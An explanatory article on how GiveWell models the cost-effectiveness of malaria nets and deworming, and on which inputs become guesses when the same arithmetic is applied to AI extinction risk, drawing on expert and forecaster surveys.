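# Extending Cost-Effectiveness Analysis from Global Health to Speculative Causes

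## How GiveWell estimates the good done per dollar

A cost-effectiveness model is an explicit calculation of how much good an intervention will probably do per dollar. It helps a donor with a fixed sum of money decide where it would do the most good. Health economists have long built such models for governments and insurers. The best-known charity that uses them is GiveWell, an American research organisation that looks for programmes that save or improve lives cheaply and recommends them to donors.

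Such a model produces an expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-four chance of averting 400 deaths, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 deaths averted, the same as a grant certain to avert 100. Starting in the 2000s, philosophers, researchers and funders applied this arithmetic to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They usually count reductions in that risk in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so cutting a risk from 10% to 9.99% is a reduction of one basis point. No trial can measure such a change, whereas most inputs to the health models have at least some data behind them.

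Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, it directed more than $400 million to charities in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. In the early 2010s it began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on causes well outside proven health charities, including criminal justice, biosecurity and the risks of artificial intelligence. That joint project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is now the largest funder of AI safety work. The two organisations still share funding and methods. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase it described as a one-off (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

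### A net campaign in Ituri

GiveWell's most familiar model covers insecticide-treated nets, which are hung over beds to block and kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys the nets, and national malaria programmes hand them out in mass campaigns, usually every three years. In August 2025, GiveWell recommended $9.6 million towards a campaign of 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Its July 2026 report on that grant sets out the model line by line. A newer version covers the whole country, but GiveWell's page on the countrywide grant gives only the main results. For most inputs in the Ituri model, GiveWell (2026) gives a best guess and a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, then shows how much the final result would change if only that input moved to either end of its range. In the table, "x" means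 multiples of a benchmark, which is explained later.

| Line of the model | Best guess | 25th–75th percentile | Final result at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18–$30 | 21x–13x |
| Children under five reached | 400,000 | | |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15%–32% | 18x–14x |
| Additional children under nets | 300,000 | | |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0–1.9 | 11x–21x |
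| Yearly malaria death rate, under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44%–1.8% | 6x–25x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40%–60% | 13x–19x |
| Under-five deaths averted | 2,500 | | |
| Cost per under-five death averted, before adjustments | $3,800 | | |
| Overall cost-effectiveness | 16x | | |
| Cost per life saved | $3,700 | | |

The arithmetic behind the $3,800 is short, but estimating the inputs takes work. At $24 per child, $9.6 million covers 400,000 children. Subtracting the 24% who would have had a net anyway leaves about 300,000. Multiplying that by 1.5 years, a death rate of 1.1% a year and a 50% reduction in deaths gives about 2,500 deaths prevented, or about $3,800 per death.

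The $24 per child depends on the price of a net. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), which covers a much larger grant for the whole of the DRC, estimates that each additional net costs about $6 to buy and deliver. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) explains most clearly how to convert cost per net into cost per child, using Uganda as its example. A net there cost $4.25, households used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17% of the population was under five. Dividing $4.25 by the product of those three numbers gives about $22 per child.

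Researchers in three of the original trials recorded net use of about 72%. GiveWell rounded this to 70% and then reduced it by a tenth, partly because some trial staff had visited homes to encourage people to use the nets, which a national campaign does not do. The 1.8 comes from AMF's household surveys, reduced by 6% because people tend to overreport good behaviour. GiveWell admits it has no data to support the 6%. For the share of children, it assumed that they sleep under nets in proportion to their numbers. GiveWell set net use in Ituri at 62% by cutting the figure for the DRC by 15%, after an outside group pointed to surveys showing unusually low net use in the province.

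The Ituri grant paid only to deliver nets that an earlier grant had bought. GiveWell still counts the full cost of buying and delivering each net, so 400,000 is the number of children that $9.6 million would reach if it had to cover both.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Estimating it means accounting for the 24% who would have slept under a net anyway, since families also get nets from clinics and shops. GiveWell's newer model has a line for this, but its 2023 model made no separate deduction. The 2023 model relied instead on the trials' control groups, in which 5% to 10% of people had nets. Most of those trials dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and GiveWell itself thought 20% was a more likely figure by 2023.

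Nets also tear, go missing and lose their insecticide. GiveWell averaged 11 field studies of one common brand and estimated that it gave 0.98 of a year's protection in its first year, 0.77 in its second and 0.52 in its third, or 2.27 years in total, compared with the nets in the trials. GiveWell then reduced the figure for Uganda to 2.0 years to account for less durable brands and for usable old nets that families throw away when new ones arrive. Nets wear out sooner in the DRC. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports, from a national survey, that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign and around 50% did two years later, with a predicted 20% after three years.

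The death rate is the least certain number in the table. Causes of death are poorly recorded wherever malaria is common, so GiveWell starts from modelled estimates by the Global Burden of Disease project and a United Nations group on child mortality. Until recently it relied almost entirely on the Global Burden of Disease project. When it brought in other sources for a grant made in December 2024, its estimate rose by 10% for the DRC and by 72% for Chad, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*. Provincial data suggested that Ituri had a higher death rate than the rest of the DRC. GiveWell had little confidence in those data, so it counted only a quarter of the difference, which put its estimate for Ituri 26% above the national average. GiveWell also adds deaths that malaria contributes to without being the recorded cause. In its latest work on the DRC, it adds 0.569 of these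 for every direct death.

Varying the death rate across its range moves the final result between 6x and 25x. Varying the effect of the nets, the only input that comes from trials, moves it only between 13x and 19x. GiveWell draws that effect mainly from a Cochrane review by Pryce and colleagues (2018), which pooled 23 randomised trials and found that handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell uses the fall in cases to estimate the fall in deaths, then adjusts it for mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide and other factors. The adjusted reduction is 50% for Ituri and ranges from 24% to 56% across the locations in GiveWell's most recent work.

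### Moral weights and the benchmark

A donor can use a cost of $3,800 per death averted to compare one malaria programme with another, but not to choose between nets, treatment for clubfoot and cash for poor families. For that choice, GiveWell uses moral weights, numbers that put different outcomes on one scale. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit of value. On the scale in GiveWell (2025), averting the death of a newborn counts as 84, of a child aged five to nine as 134, of a forty-year-old as 86 and of someone over eighty as 12. Averting the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. In GiveWell's net models of 2023 and 2024, averting an average under-five death from malaria counts as 116.

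GiveWell has changed these numbers considerably. In 2008 it declined to choose any and left the judgement to donors. By 2017 it was combining weights set by individual staff members, which by early 2019 gave 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. The staff understood the models but had limited insight into the lives of the people the programmes reached, and the weights shifted as employees came and went. So in 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents put more weight than the staff had on averting deaths relative to raising incomes, and they valued young children's lives well above adults', the reverse of the staff's ranking. GiveWell raised both figures to 100. It then based the differences by age on a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors, which did not ask them to compare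 averting deaths with raising incomes.

GiveWell commissioned further studies in 2025 to address the concern that people answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, as IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* explains. In pilots in Kenya and India, the researchers asked respondents to explain the choice back to them, gave them time to think, and tried designs meant to reward truthful answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of extra cash recipients would make them choose a cash programme over one that saved one more child. When the alternative to cash was family planning for a young woman not yet pregnant, nearly everyone refused to trade. IDinsight recommended keeping the 2019 method for weighing deaths against income.

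Taken literally, a refusal to accept any amount of income in exchange for a life gives life an infinite weight, which cannot be averaged with finite answers. Turning such refusals into a figure like 100 therefore requires a judgement that the respondents did not supply. IDinsight leaves open whether the refusals express moral conviction or an unwillingness to engage with the question. GiveWell calls its whole approach to the weights unsatisfactory and says it grew out of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. It has begun to hedge by applying a separate threshold to a new portfolio of programmes that raise incomes, set as if income gains were worth twice their standard weight.

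GiveWell's benchmark for comparing programmes is the good done per dollar by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell chose it. Doubling such a person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit of value. GiveWell estimates that this costs roughly $330, so the benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar. (The $2.15 is in 2017 dollars adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, so multiplying it by 365 does not give the cost.) A programme at 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, and GiveWell funds only programmes above a certain multiple.

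Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households. GiveWell re-examined the evidence and concluded that GiveDirectly's programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. According to GiveDirectly, nearly half of the increase came from a study in Kenya, which found that the money also raised the incomes of people who had received none. If GiveWell had kept GiveDirectly as the benchmark, every other charity's multiple would have fallen to a third or a quarter of its old value, even if the charity's work had not changed. GiveWell adopted the present definition partly because it yields nearly the same number as before.

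### From 9x to 16x

Averting a young child's death in Ituri costs $3,800 and is valued at 116 units, or about 0.03 units per dollar. GiveWell puts this at 9 times the benchmark. Dividing by the published benchmark of 0.003 gives 10, and rounding in that benchmark would explain the difference. Young children's lives saved make up 63% of the benefits in the model. Averted deaths among older children and adults contribute 17%, and higher incomes later in life 21%. Including all these benefits raises the estimate from 9 to about 14 times the benchmark.

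The evidence is weakest for the income share. GiveWell infers from two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria in the Americas and India that each childhood case averted raises adult income by 0.6% over 40 years of work. In 2023 it was already discounting those studies by 70%, but said it was still nervous that so much of the total depended on them. As a check, it compares the result with other child health programmes that may raise later incomes, such as deworming.

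GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks that the main lines leave out, such as savings on treating the sick, and takes off 25% for factors specific to the charity and the place. That deduction was 4% in a similar table for Nigeria. It is larger for Ituri because the area is insecure, few people can check on a distribution there, and nets may disappear on the way.

The last deduction accounts for what other funders would have done. If GiveWell pays for a campaign that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria would otherwise have paid for, it in effect finances whatever the Global Fund does with the money it saves. GiveWell calls this "funging". It removed 32% of the value in the 2023 Ugandan model but removes only 4% in Ituri, because the United States had cut its foreign aid, the Global Fund had trimmed its grants in turn, and GiveWell saw only a 5% chance that anyone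 else would step in. The deduction is usually smaller than the chance of displacement, since displaced money still does some good elsewhere. GiveWell roughly estimates that the Global Fund's average programme is about five times as cost-effective as the cash benchmark. Multiplying 14x by all these adjustments gives the 16x in the table.

GiveWell does not show how it gets from $3,800 per under-five death averted to $3,700 per life saved, but the published figures allow a reasonable guess. Including deaths averted among older people lowers the cost per life saved, while the deductions for the charity and for other funders raise it. With the age weights from the 2023 model, these effects nearly cancel, giving about $3,750 per life saved.

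Displacement matters much more in the nationwide grant of May 2026, which at $276 million is the largest GiveWell has made. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million of them as additional. GiveWell expects that without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund spends about the same amount on delivery alone. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or about one per $4,100, and again rates it at 16x. For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for nets funded from 2022 to 2024.

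GiveWell calls these figures "extremely rough" and writes that they "should not be taken literally due to the significant uncertainty around them". It publishes them to compare grants, and because building a model forces its staff to think through the relevant questions. The process is meant far more to establish whether a programme clears the threshold than to rank the programmes that do. For the nationwide grant, the middle half of the plausible results runs from 5.4x to 20.8x, and the lower end is just below the multiple GiveWell then required.

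### What the model needs from the evidence

For all its guesswork, the net model depends on four things that GiveWell can largely take for granted in global health:

1. Randomised trials of the intervention exist.
2. Their results carry over to other places and later years.
3. Somebody can observe the outcomes, or something close to them.
4. Researchers can find errors and correct them.

The trials supply only one of the inputs. Death rates come from statistical models, the income effect from historical evidence, and the behaviour of other funders largely from conversations with them. The trials establish whether nets prevent malaria and by roughly how much, which conversations could not. Once that is known, a mistake in another input will usually make the result too high or too low by some factor, but it will not make a useless programme look good.

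It is less certain that the trial results apply to today's campaigns. The nets in the trials needed regular retreatment with insecticide, and mosquitoes then had far less resistance to it. GiveWell adjusts for differences in use, decay and resistance, but for years it had little way to check whether those adjustments were right. In 2026, its researchers used a household survey from the DRC to compare children born just after a net campaign in their province with children born just before it. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, mortality was 16% lower among those born in the year after a campaign. This is close to GiveWell's model, which implied a fall of at most about 14%. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so it includes no effect. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign is statistically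 significant (p = 0.021). GiveWell has said publicly that the campaigns significantly reduced the risk of child death, which is a more confident claim than the 16% estimate warrants. An independent researcher has since been hired to replicate the analysis, and GiveWell is reviewing the findings.

Nobody can identify a particular child whom a net saved, but people can take some measurement at each step between hanging a net and preventing a death. AMF's surveyors usually count the nets hanging in bedrooms 9, 18 and 27 months after a campaign, blood tests detect infections, and mothers report child deaths in national surveys. People therefore have a chance of noticing a failure at any step within a few years.

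GiveWell has been slowest to meet the condition of correction. In 2023 it acknowledged as a weakness that it had paid less attention to checking its past predictions about nets than to making new ones. It lowered its Ituri estimate from 19x in December 2024 to 16x eight months later, after reconsidering net use and the risk of losses. The grant page also includes forecasts that can be checked later, such as a 40% chance that GiveWell will conclude by the end of 2028 that net use in Ituri is more than 10% below the national average. One premise changed in February 2026, when the Global Fund's team for the DRC told GiveWell that it might be able to keep its original commitments to that year's campaigns after all.

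## Deworming, where one study carries the estimate

GiveWell has directed more than $163 million since 2010 to charities that treat children for parasitic worms, according to *A can of worms*, a report by the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness. The evidence for deworming is much weaker than the evidence for bed nets.

In a mass deworming programme, teachers or health workers give pills to every child in an area where worms are common. Albendazole kills hookworm, roundworm and whipworm, which spread through soil. Praziquantel kills the parasites that cause schistosomiasis, which people catch from infested water. Nobody tests the children first, because the drugs have only minor side effects and testing costs 4 to 10 times as much as treatment, according to *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024). GiveWell's *Combination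 Deworming* (2013, last updated in March 2025) puts the cost at about $0.50 per person treated.

Worms rarely kill, so deworming cannot be valued mainly for averting deaths, as bed nets are. GiveWell finds little evidence that treatment improves children's general health in the short run. Nearly all the value in its model comes from the possibility that dewormed children earn more as adults, and the evidence for that comes from one group of children in Busia, a county in western Kenya.

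### Twenty years in Busia

In the late 1990s the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a deworming programme in 75 Kenyan schools. The charity that ran it apparently would not let them assign schools by lottery, so the schools were listed alphabetically and assigned in rotation to three groups, as GiveWell's *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (2016) recounts. The first group began treatment in 1998, the second in 1999, and the third after the experiment ended. Miguel and Kremer reported in 2004 that absence from school fell by about a quarter, though test scores did not change. Pupils who took no pills also seemed to benefit, both in the treated schools and in schools nearby, presumably because they were exposed to fewer worms.

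About ten years later, researchers traced the former pupils. Those in the first two groups had received 2.4 more years of deworming on average than those in the third, and they earned 15% more from work outside farming. In *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (2021), Hamory, Miguel and colleagues followed the same people for up to 20 years after treatment and traced 84% of them. The treated group consumed 14% more than the others and earned 13% more per hour. Most of the gain went to men and to people who were older when the programme ran. GiveWell helped pay for the last round of surveys.

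Other results from Busia also suggest lasting benefits. Infants who lived near the treated schools did better on cognitive tests ten years later. In some schools the charity charged parents a fee, which cut the number of children taking pills by about 80%. Pupils there did somewhat worse as adults, though the difference was not always statistically significant. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that under-five mortality was 22% lower among the children of the treated group. But all these findings come from one population, at a time when floods linked to El Niño had made heavy worm infections unusually common. If something peculiar to that place and time produced the gains, it would affect the results of every follow-up.

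GiveWell has withdrawn supporting evidence it once cited from two other places, Uganda and the American South. In Uganda, an apparent gain in test scores became indistinguishable from zero once the researcher Kevin Croke added four more years of data. David Roodman, a senior adviser to GiveWell, reanalysed a well-known study of an early-twentieth-century hookworm campaign in the American South and concluded that it did not provide robust evidence of lasting benefits. Croke and colleagues still count the American evidence in deworming's favour.

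Roodman also checked the Kenyan data for signs that the three groups of schools had differed before treatment began. He became more confident in the earnings result but less confident that it would hold elsewhere. Epidemiologists rate the trial at high risk of bias, partly because of the alphabetical assignment and partly because pupils knew whether they were getting pills. Roodman replied that, in medical trials, flaws of this general kind are associated with effects exaggerated by something like 10% or 22%, depending on the flaw. GiveWell was already discounting the Kenyan result by about 99%.

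### The "worm wars"

In 2015, epidemiologists including Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey published two critical reanalyses of the 2004 paper. They reproduced it with the original data and code, then reanalysed the data with their own methods. Both sides came to agree that Miguel and Kremer had overestimated how far the benefits spread to neighbouring schools, but they still disputed the effect on attendance. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (2015) that the evidence still showed mass deworming to be a cost-effective investment where worms are widespread.

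The day after the reanalyses appeared, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of deworming trials. It reported "quite substantial evidence that deworming programmes do not show benefit". The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews evidence on social policy, published a similar conclusion in 2017. It estimated the average effect on school attendance at 1%, with a confidence interval from −1% to 3%, according to *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, a later review that pooled data on individual children.

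GiveWell's estimate counts income, so attendance matters little to it. The reviews are a more serious problem for the estimate, because if deworming barely changes children's health or schooling, it is hard to see how it could raise their incomes a decade or two later.

The rival reviewers have reached nearly the same estimate of deworming's effect on weight, which many of the trials measured. Cochrane's pooled estimate was a gain of 0.08 kg in 2015 and 0.11 kg in 2019, and Croke and colleagues estimated 0.14 kg in 2024. The two groups disagree mostly about whether the gain could be zero. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports Cochrane's 2019 interval as −0.01 to 0.24 kg, which just includes zero. Croke and colleagues' interval is 0.05 to 0.23 kg. It is narrower because they added five studies that Cochrane had left out and took different, generally more precise, figures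 from eight others. Three of Croke's group of seven (Hamory, Kremer and Miguel) also worked on the Kenyan studies.

Even with a weight gain this small, deworming is good value compared with other nutrition programmes. Croke and colleagues estimate that where worms are common, spending $1,000 on deworming adds about 145 kg in total across all the children treated, compared with about 6 kg for school meals. But such a small gain per child does little to explain a 13% rise in adult earnings.

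### From earnings to a multiple of cash

GiveWell starts with the average effect on income and consumption across the surveys at about 10, 15 and 20 years. GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen reports this average as 0.109 on a logarithmic scale, or a rise of roughly 11%, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023).

GiveWell multiplies the measured 11% effect by 13%, its "replicability adjustment", which is a guess at how much of the effect would reappear in a perfect rerun of the experiment under the same conditions. It gets the 13% by combining the trial result with a prior, meaning what it would have believed about deworming without the trial. Based on evidence about health and other ways deworming might raise earnings, it would have expected incomes to rise by about 1%. Adding the trial result raises that estimate to about 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

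If GiveWell ignored the trial and used its prior alone, the estimate would still be about 70% of its present size, so the trial adds less to the estimate than the dispute over it might suggest. The trial is the main reason to take an effect on income seriously, but someone who thinks the true effect is zero has to reject the 1% prior too. Cohen says that figure comes from a rough analysis with several subjective assessments.

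GiveWell then assumes that the higher income begins eight years after treatment, when the children start work, and lasts for 40 years. Because a doubling is worth 1 unit, a 1.4% rise for a year is worth about 0.02 units. GiveWell discounts later income and, it appears, divides the gain by the extra years of treatment in the trial. Each year of deworming is then worth about 0.17 units. At $0.50 per treatment, deworming would be more than 100 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's cash benchmark if children had as many worms as those in Busia did in the late 1990s.

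Children today have far fewer worms than children in the Busia trial did, so GiveWell makes a second large deduction, explained in its *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model*. It counts only moderate and heavy infections, although most infections are light, and treats a heavy one as equal to four moderate ones. A district where 4% of children have a moderate infection and 1% have a heavy one scores 8%. GiveWell weights the scores by species of worm, divides the result by the equivalent figure for Busia during the trial, and scales the benefit down in proportion. When GiveWell adopted this method in 2020, along with new data on infections, its estimate for the deworming charity Sightsavers rose from 7.2 to 11.2 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

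In 2024, GiveWell put deworming in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, at 10x. At $0.50 per treatment, the figure would be more than 100x before the deduction for lighter infections, so that deduction would have to remove about nine-tenths of the benefit. Multiplying the remaining tenth by the 13% leaves about 1% of the effect measured in Busia, which fits Roodman's description of a discount of some 99%.

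Because the steps multiply, the final estimate moves almost in proportion to the replicability adjustment. Recalculating GiveWell's estimates for Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and for Nigeria outside Lagos with other values gives the following:

| Share of the measured effect kept | Rise in income | Nigeria | Khyber Pakhtunkhwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no discount) | 11% | 85x–115x | 77x |
| 26% | 2.8% | 22x–30x | 20x |
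| 13% (GiveWell's figure) | 1.4% | 11x–15x | 10x |
| 6.5% | 0.7% | 5.5x–7.5x | 5x |
| 1.3% | 0.14% | 1.1x–1.5x | 1x |

GiveWell's funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, was between 8x and 10x in 2025. Halving the adjustment puts both programmes below the bar, while doubling it puts both above 16x, the average GiveWell reports for all its grants that year.

No existing data can settle whether 6.5%, 13% or 26% is right. In an older post on its methods, GiveWell described the adjustment as "not well-grounded in data". SoGive, another charity evaluator, built its own adjustment in *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), using evidence about weight gain, schooling and cognition as well as earnings.

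### Whether the effect fades

In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute argued in *Deworming and decay* that GiveWell's model did not match the survey data. The model held the gain constant for 40 years, but in the surveys it shrank from 0.23 on the logarithmic scale after about 10 years to 0.19 after 15 and 0.07 after 20.

GiveWell accepted that it should allow for decay and credited the institute, but it gave only 50% weight to the view that the decline was real. Cohen pointed out that the three estimates are noisy and that a quarter of the participants were still in school at the first survey. The later surveys also counted farm profits, which the first did not. GiveWell briefly reviewed ten other studies that followed people from childhood into working life. Three found that effects on income shrank over time, two found that they grew, and five had mixed results.

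To model the decline, GiveWell applied a separate sceptical discount to each survey. It discounted the largest effects most, leaving gains of 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. The decline was therefore about 20% in the model, compared with about 70% in the data. Including this decline lowered the lifetime value of deworming by 19%, and giving it half weight lowered the overall estimate by about 10%. GiveWell's estimate for Lagos, for instance, fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times cash.

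The correction is small because GiveWell had already discounted most of the effect before considering whether it faded. Anyone who trusts the surveys more than GiveWell does would expect a larger initial gain, which would raise the estimate, and a steeper decline afterwards, which would lower it.

### After the top charities list

In August 2022, GiveWell removed all four of its recommended deworming programmes from its list of top charities. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, a Devex article, reported that uncertainty about impact was now enough to keep a programme off the list, and that the old dispute with the epidemiologists did not seem to have influenced the decision. In a statement published by Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, one of the four programmes, GiveWell said its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness had not changed. GiveWell continued to fund Deworm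 the World from other money.

Before the adjustment for decay, the estimates ranged from −1x on Unguja, an island in Zanzibar, to 38.3x in Kenya. Keeping them up to date took a lot of work for fairly small grants. In June 2023, GiveWell made a final grant of $1.5 million for programmes in Burundi and Mauritania, having judged that its researchers' time would do more good on larger opportunities.

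GiveWell no longer considered deworming a high priority by May 2025, when it recommended $1.4 million for Deworm the World. The grant continued support in four Nigerian states and funded a final year, 2027, in Kenya and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. GiveWell chose not to update its earlier estimate of 11x to 15x for Nigeria.

The Kenyan programme's success had made its estimate less reliable. GiveWell assumes in its model that without its funding, children would face the same risk of worms as before the programme began. But between 2012 and the survey of 2021–22, the share of Kenyan children with soil-transmitted worms fell from 32.3% to 5.8%. If treatment stopped, infections might return only partly to their earlier level, and another year of pills would then prevent far fewer infections than GiveWell's model implies. GiveWell says it cannot quantify the benefit of continuing because there is little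 evidence on how quickly worms return.

In January 2026, GiveWell published a review of about $10 million in grants made since 2013 to help Indian states run their deworming days. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), government figures for five states showed coverage rising from about 55% to about 80% within three years. Crediting the programme with the whole increase would give an estimate of about 25x. GiveWell's best guess was 8x, with a range from 2x at the 25th percentile to 16x at the 75th, and it concluded that it would make the grants again. GiveWell did not re-examine its assumptions about lifetime income in the review, so the range leaves out the largest source of doubt.

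### A small chance of a large effect

In 2016 GiveWell said that deworming might have a huge impact but might have close to zero impact. An expected rise in income of 1.4% could come either from a 13% chance that the full effect measured in Busia is real, with no effect otherwise, or from near certainty that deworming raises income by 1.4%. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody would much prefer the second.

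The overall discount of 99% allows for deworming having a smaller effect today than it did in Busia, so it doesn't mean that deworming has a 99% chance of doing nothing. GiveWell's Roodman pointed out that children today may need treatment less than those in Busia did, because they have fewer worms or are healthier in other ways. There is still a case for deworming after such a heavy discount because the pills cost so little.

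Arguments for work on extinction risk often take the same form, with a much smaller probability and a much larger effect. But the Busia study had a comparison group, and surveyors asked people what they earned. The 13% is a judgement about how far to trust that result, and further measurements can show it to be wrong. New data have already led GiveWell to withdraw its Ugandan evidence and to doubt its Kenyan estimate. Another survey of the Busia pupils will add detailed figures on consumption.

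A trial elsewhere would be a stronger test. In a follow-up post, GiveWell (2017) noted that more research would cost a small fraction of the tens of millions of dollars that charities and governments were spending on mass deworming each year, although the long-run results would take a long time. With extinction risk, researchers have no measured effect to discount, and they could not learn from a later survey whether a particular grant had lowered the risk.

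## Which inputs become guesses when the cause is AI risk

Models of projects to reduce existential risk usually come down to one formula:

good per dollar = (baseline risk × fraction of that risk removed × value of avoiding the catastrophe) ÷ cost

The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe by some date if nobody funds the project. GiveWell's bed-net model has the same structure, with the malaria death rate as its baseline. Both kinds of model also have to account for what would have happened anyway, how long the benefit lasts and any harm the work does.

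| Line of the model | Malaria nets in Ituri | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price of buying and delivering nets | Size of the grant |
| Baseline risk | Statistical models built on patchy death records | Opinions of experts and forecasters |
| Fraction of risk removed | 23 randomised trials, with adjustments | The modeller's judgement |
| What would have happened anyway | Other sources of nets, and other funders' plans | A guess about other researchers, companies and governments |
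| How long the benefit lasts | Field studies of how nets wear out | A guess about how long a method or policy stays useful |
| Harm | Part of a general adjustment for drawbacks | A guess at the chance that the work raises the risk |
| Value | Moral weights, based partly on surveys | The number of people alive, with or without future generations |

Cost is the only input that is still measured, and even that measurement can be incomplete. According to saulius (2019), in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, charities incur a hidden cost when they hire people who would otherwise have done good elsewhere. If a researcher leaves a useful job to take up a grant, the full cost includes the good they would have done in that job as well as their salary.

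If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a $1 billion programme removes 1% of that risk, the risk falls from 10% to 9.9%, or by 10 basis points. With 8 billion people alive, the programme saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If the risk is only 1% and the programme removes 0.01% of it, the same $1 billion saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. GiveWell's figure for the nets in Ituri was $3,700 per life saved, so the programme costs either about a thirtieth as much per life as the nets or about 34 times as much. To match the nets, it would have to lower the risk by about a third of a basis point.

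These figures count only people alive today and assume the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill them. Adding future generations would make both versions look more cost-effective but leave the thousandfold gap between them. The baseline risk accounts for a factor of 10 in that gap, and the fraction of risk removed accounts for a factor of 100. A modeller can find a survey to support either baseline but has nothing comparable to cite for the fraction removed.

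### The baseline risk

Some of the most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

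To get a single baseline from these answers, a modeller has to decide how likely rapid progress is. The event in the question is also much milder than extinction. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the $1 billion programme in the first example would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each.

People who work on the problem give much higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warn that people who choose this work have probably already concluded that the risk is large. The same kind of selection affects public audiences. Before a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential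 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

The summit's question also combined two outcomes that may need very different values in a model. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. In the comments on the survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction, so one person's beliefs can give a baseline of 35% or 9%, depending on whether the model is about takeover or extinction.

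The choice of average matters too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered a question on the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A modeller who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because it is the probability one gets by picking a respondent at random and adopting their view. Using the mean makes any project look about three times as good as using the median does. Researchers may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but a preference about policy cannot go into the formula.

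These disagreements are old, and discussion has done little to narrow them. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts debated their forecasts for several months. By the end, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at about 2%, while the median expert put it at 12%. Forecasts of extinction from AI varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

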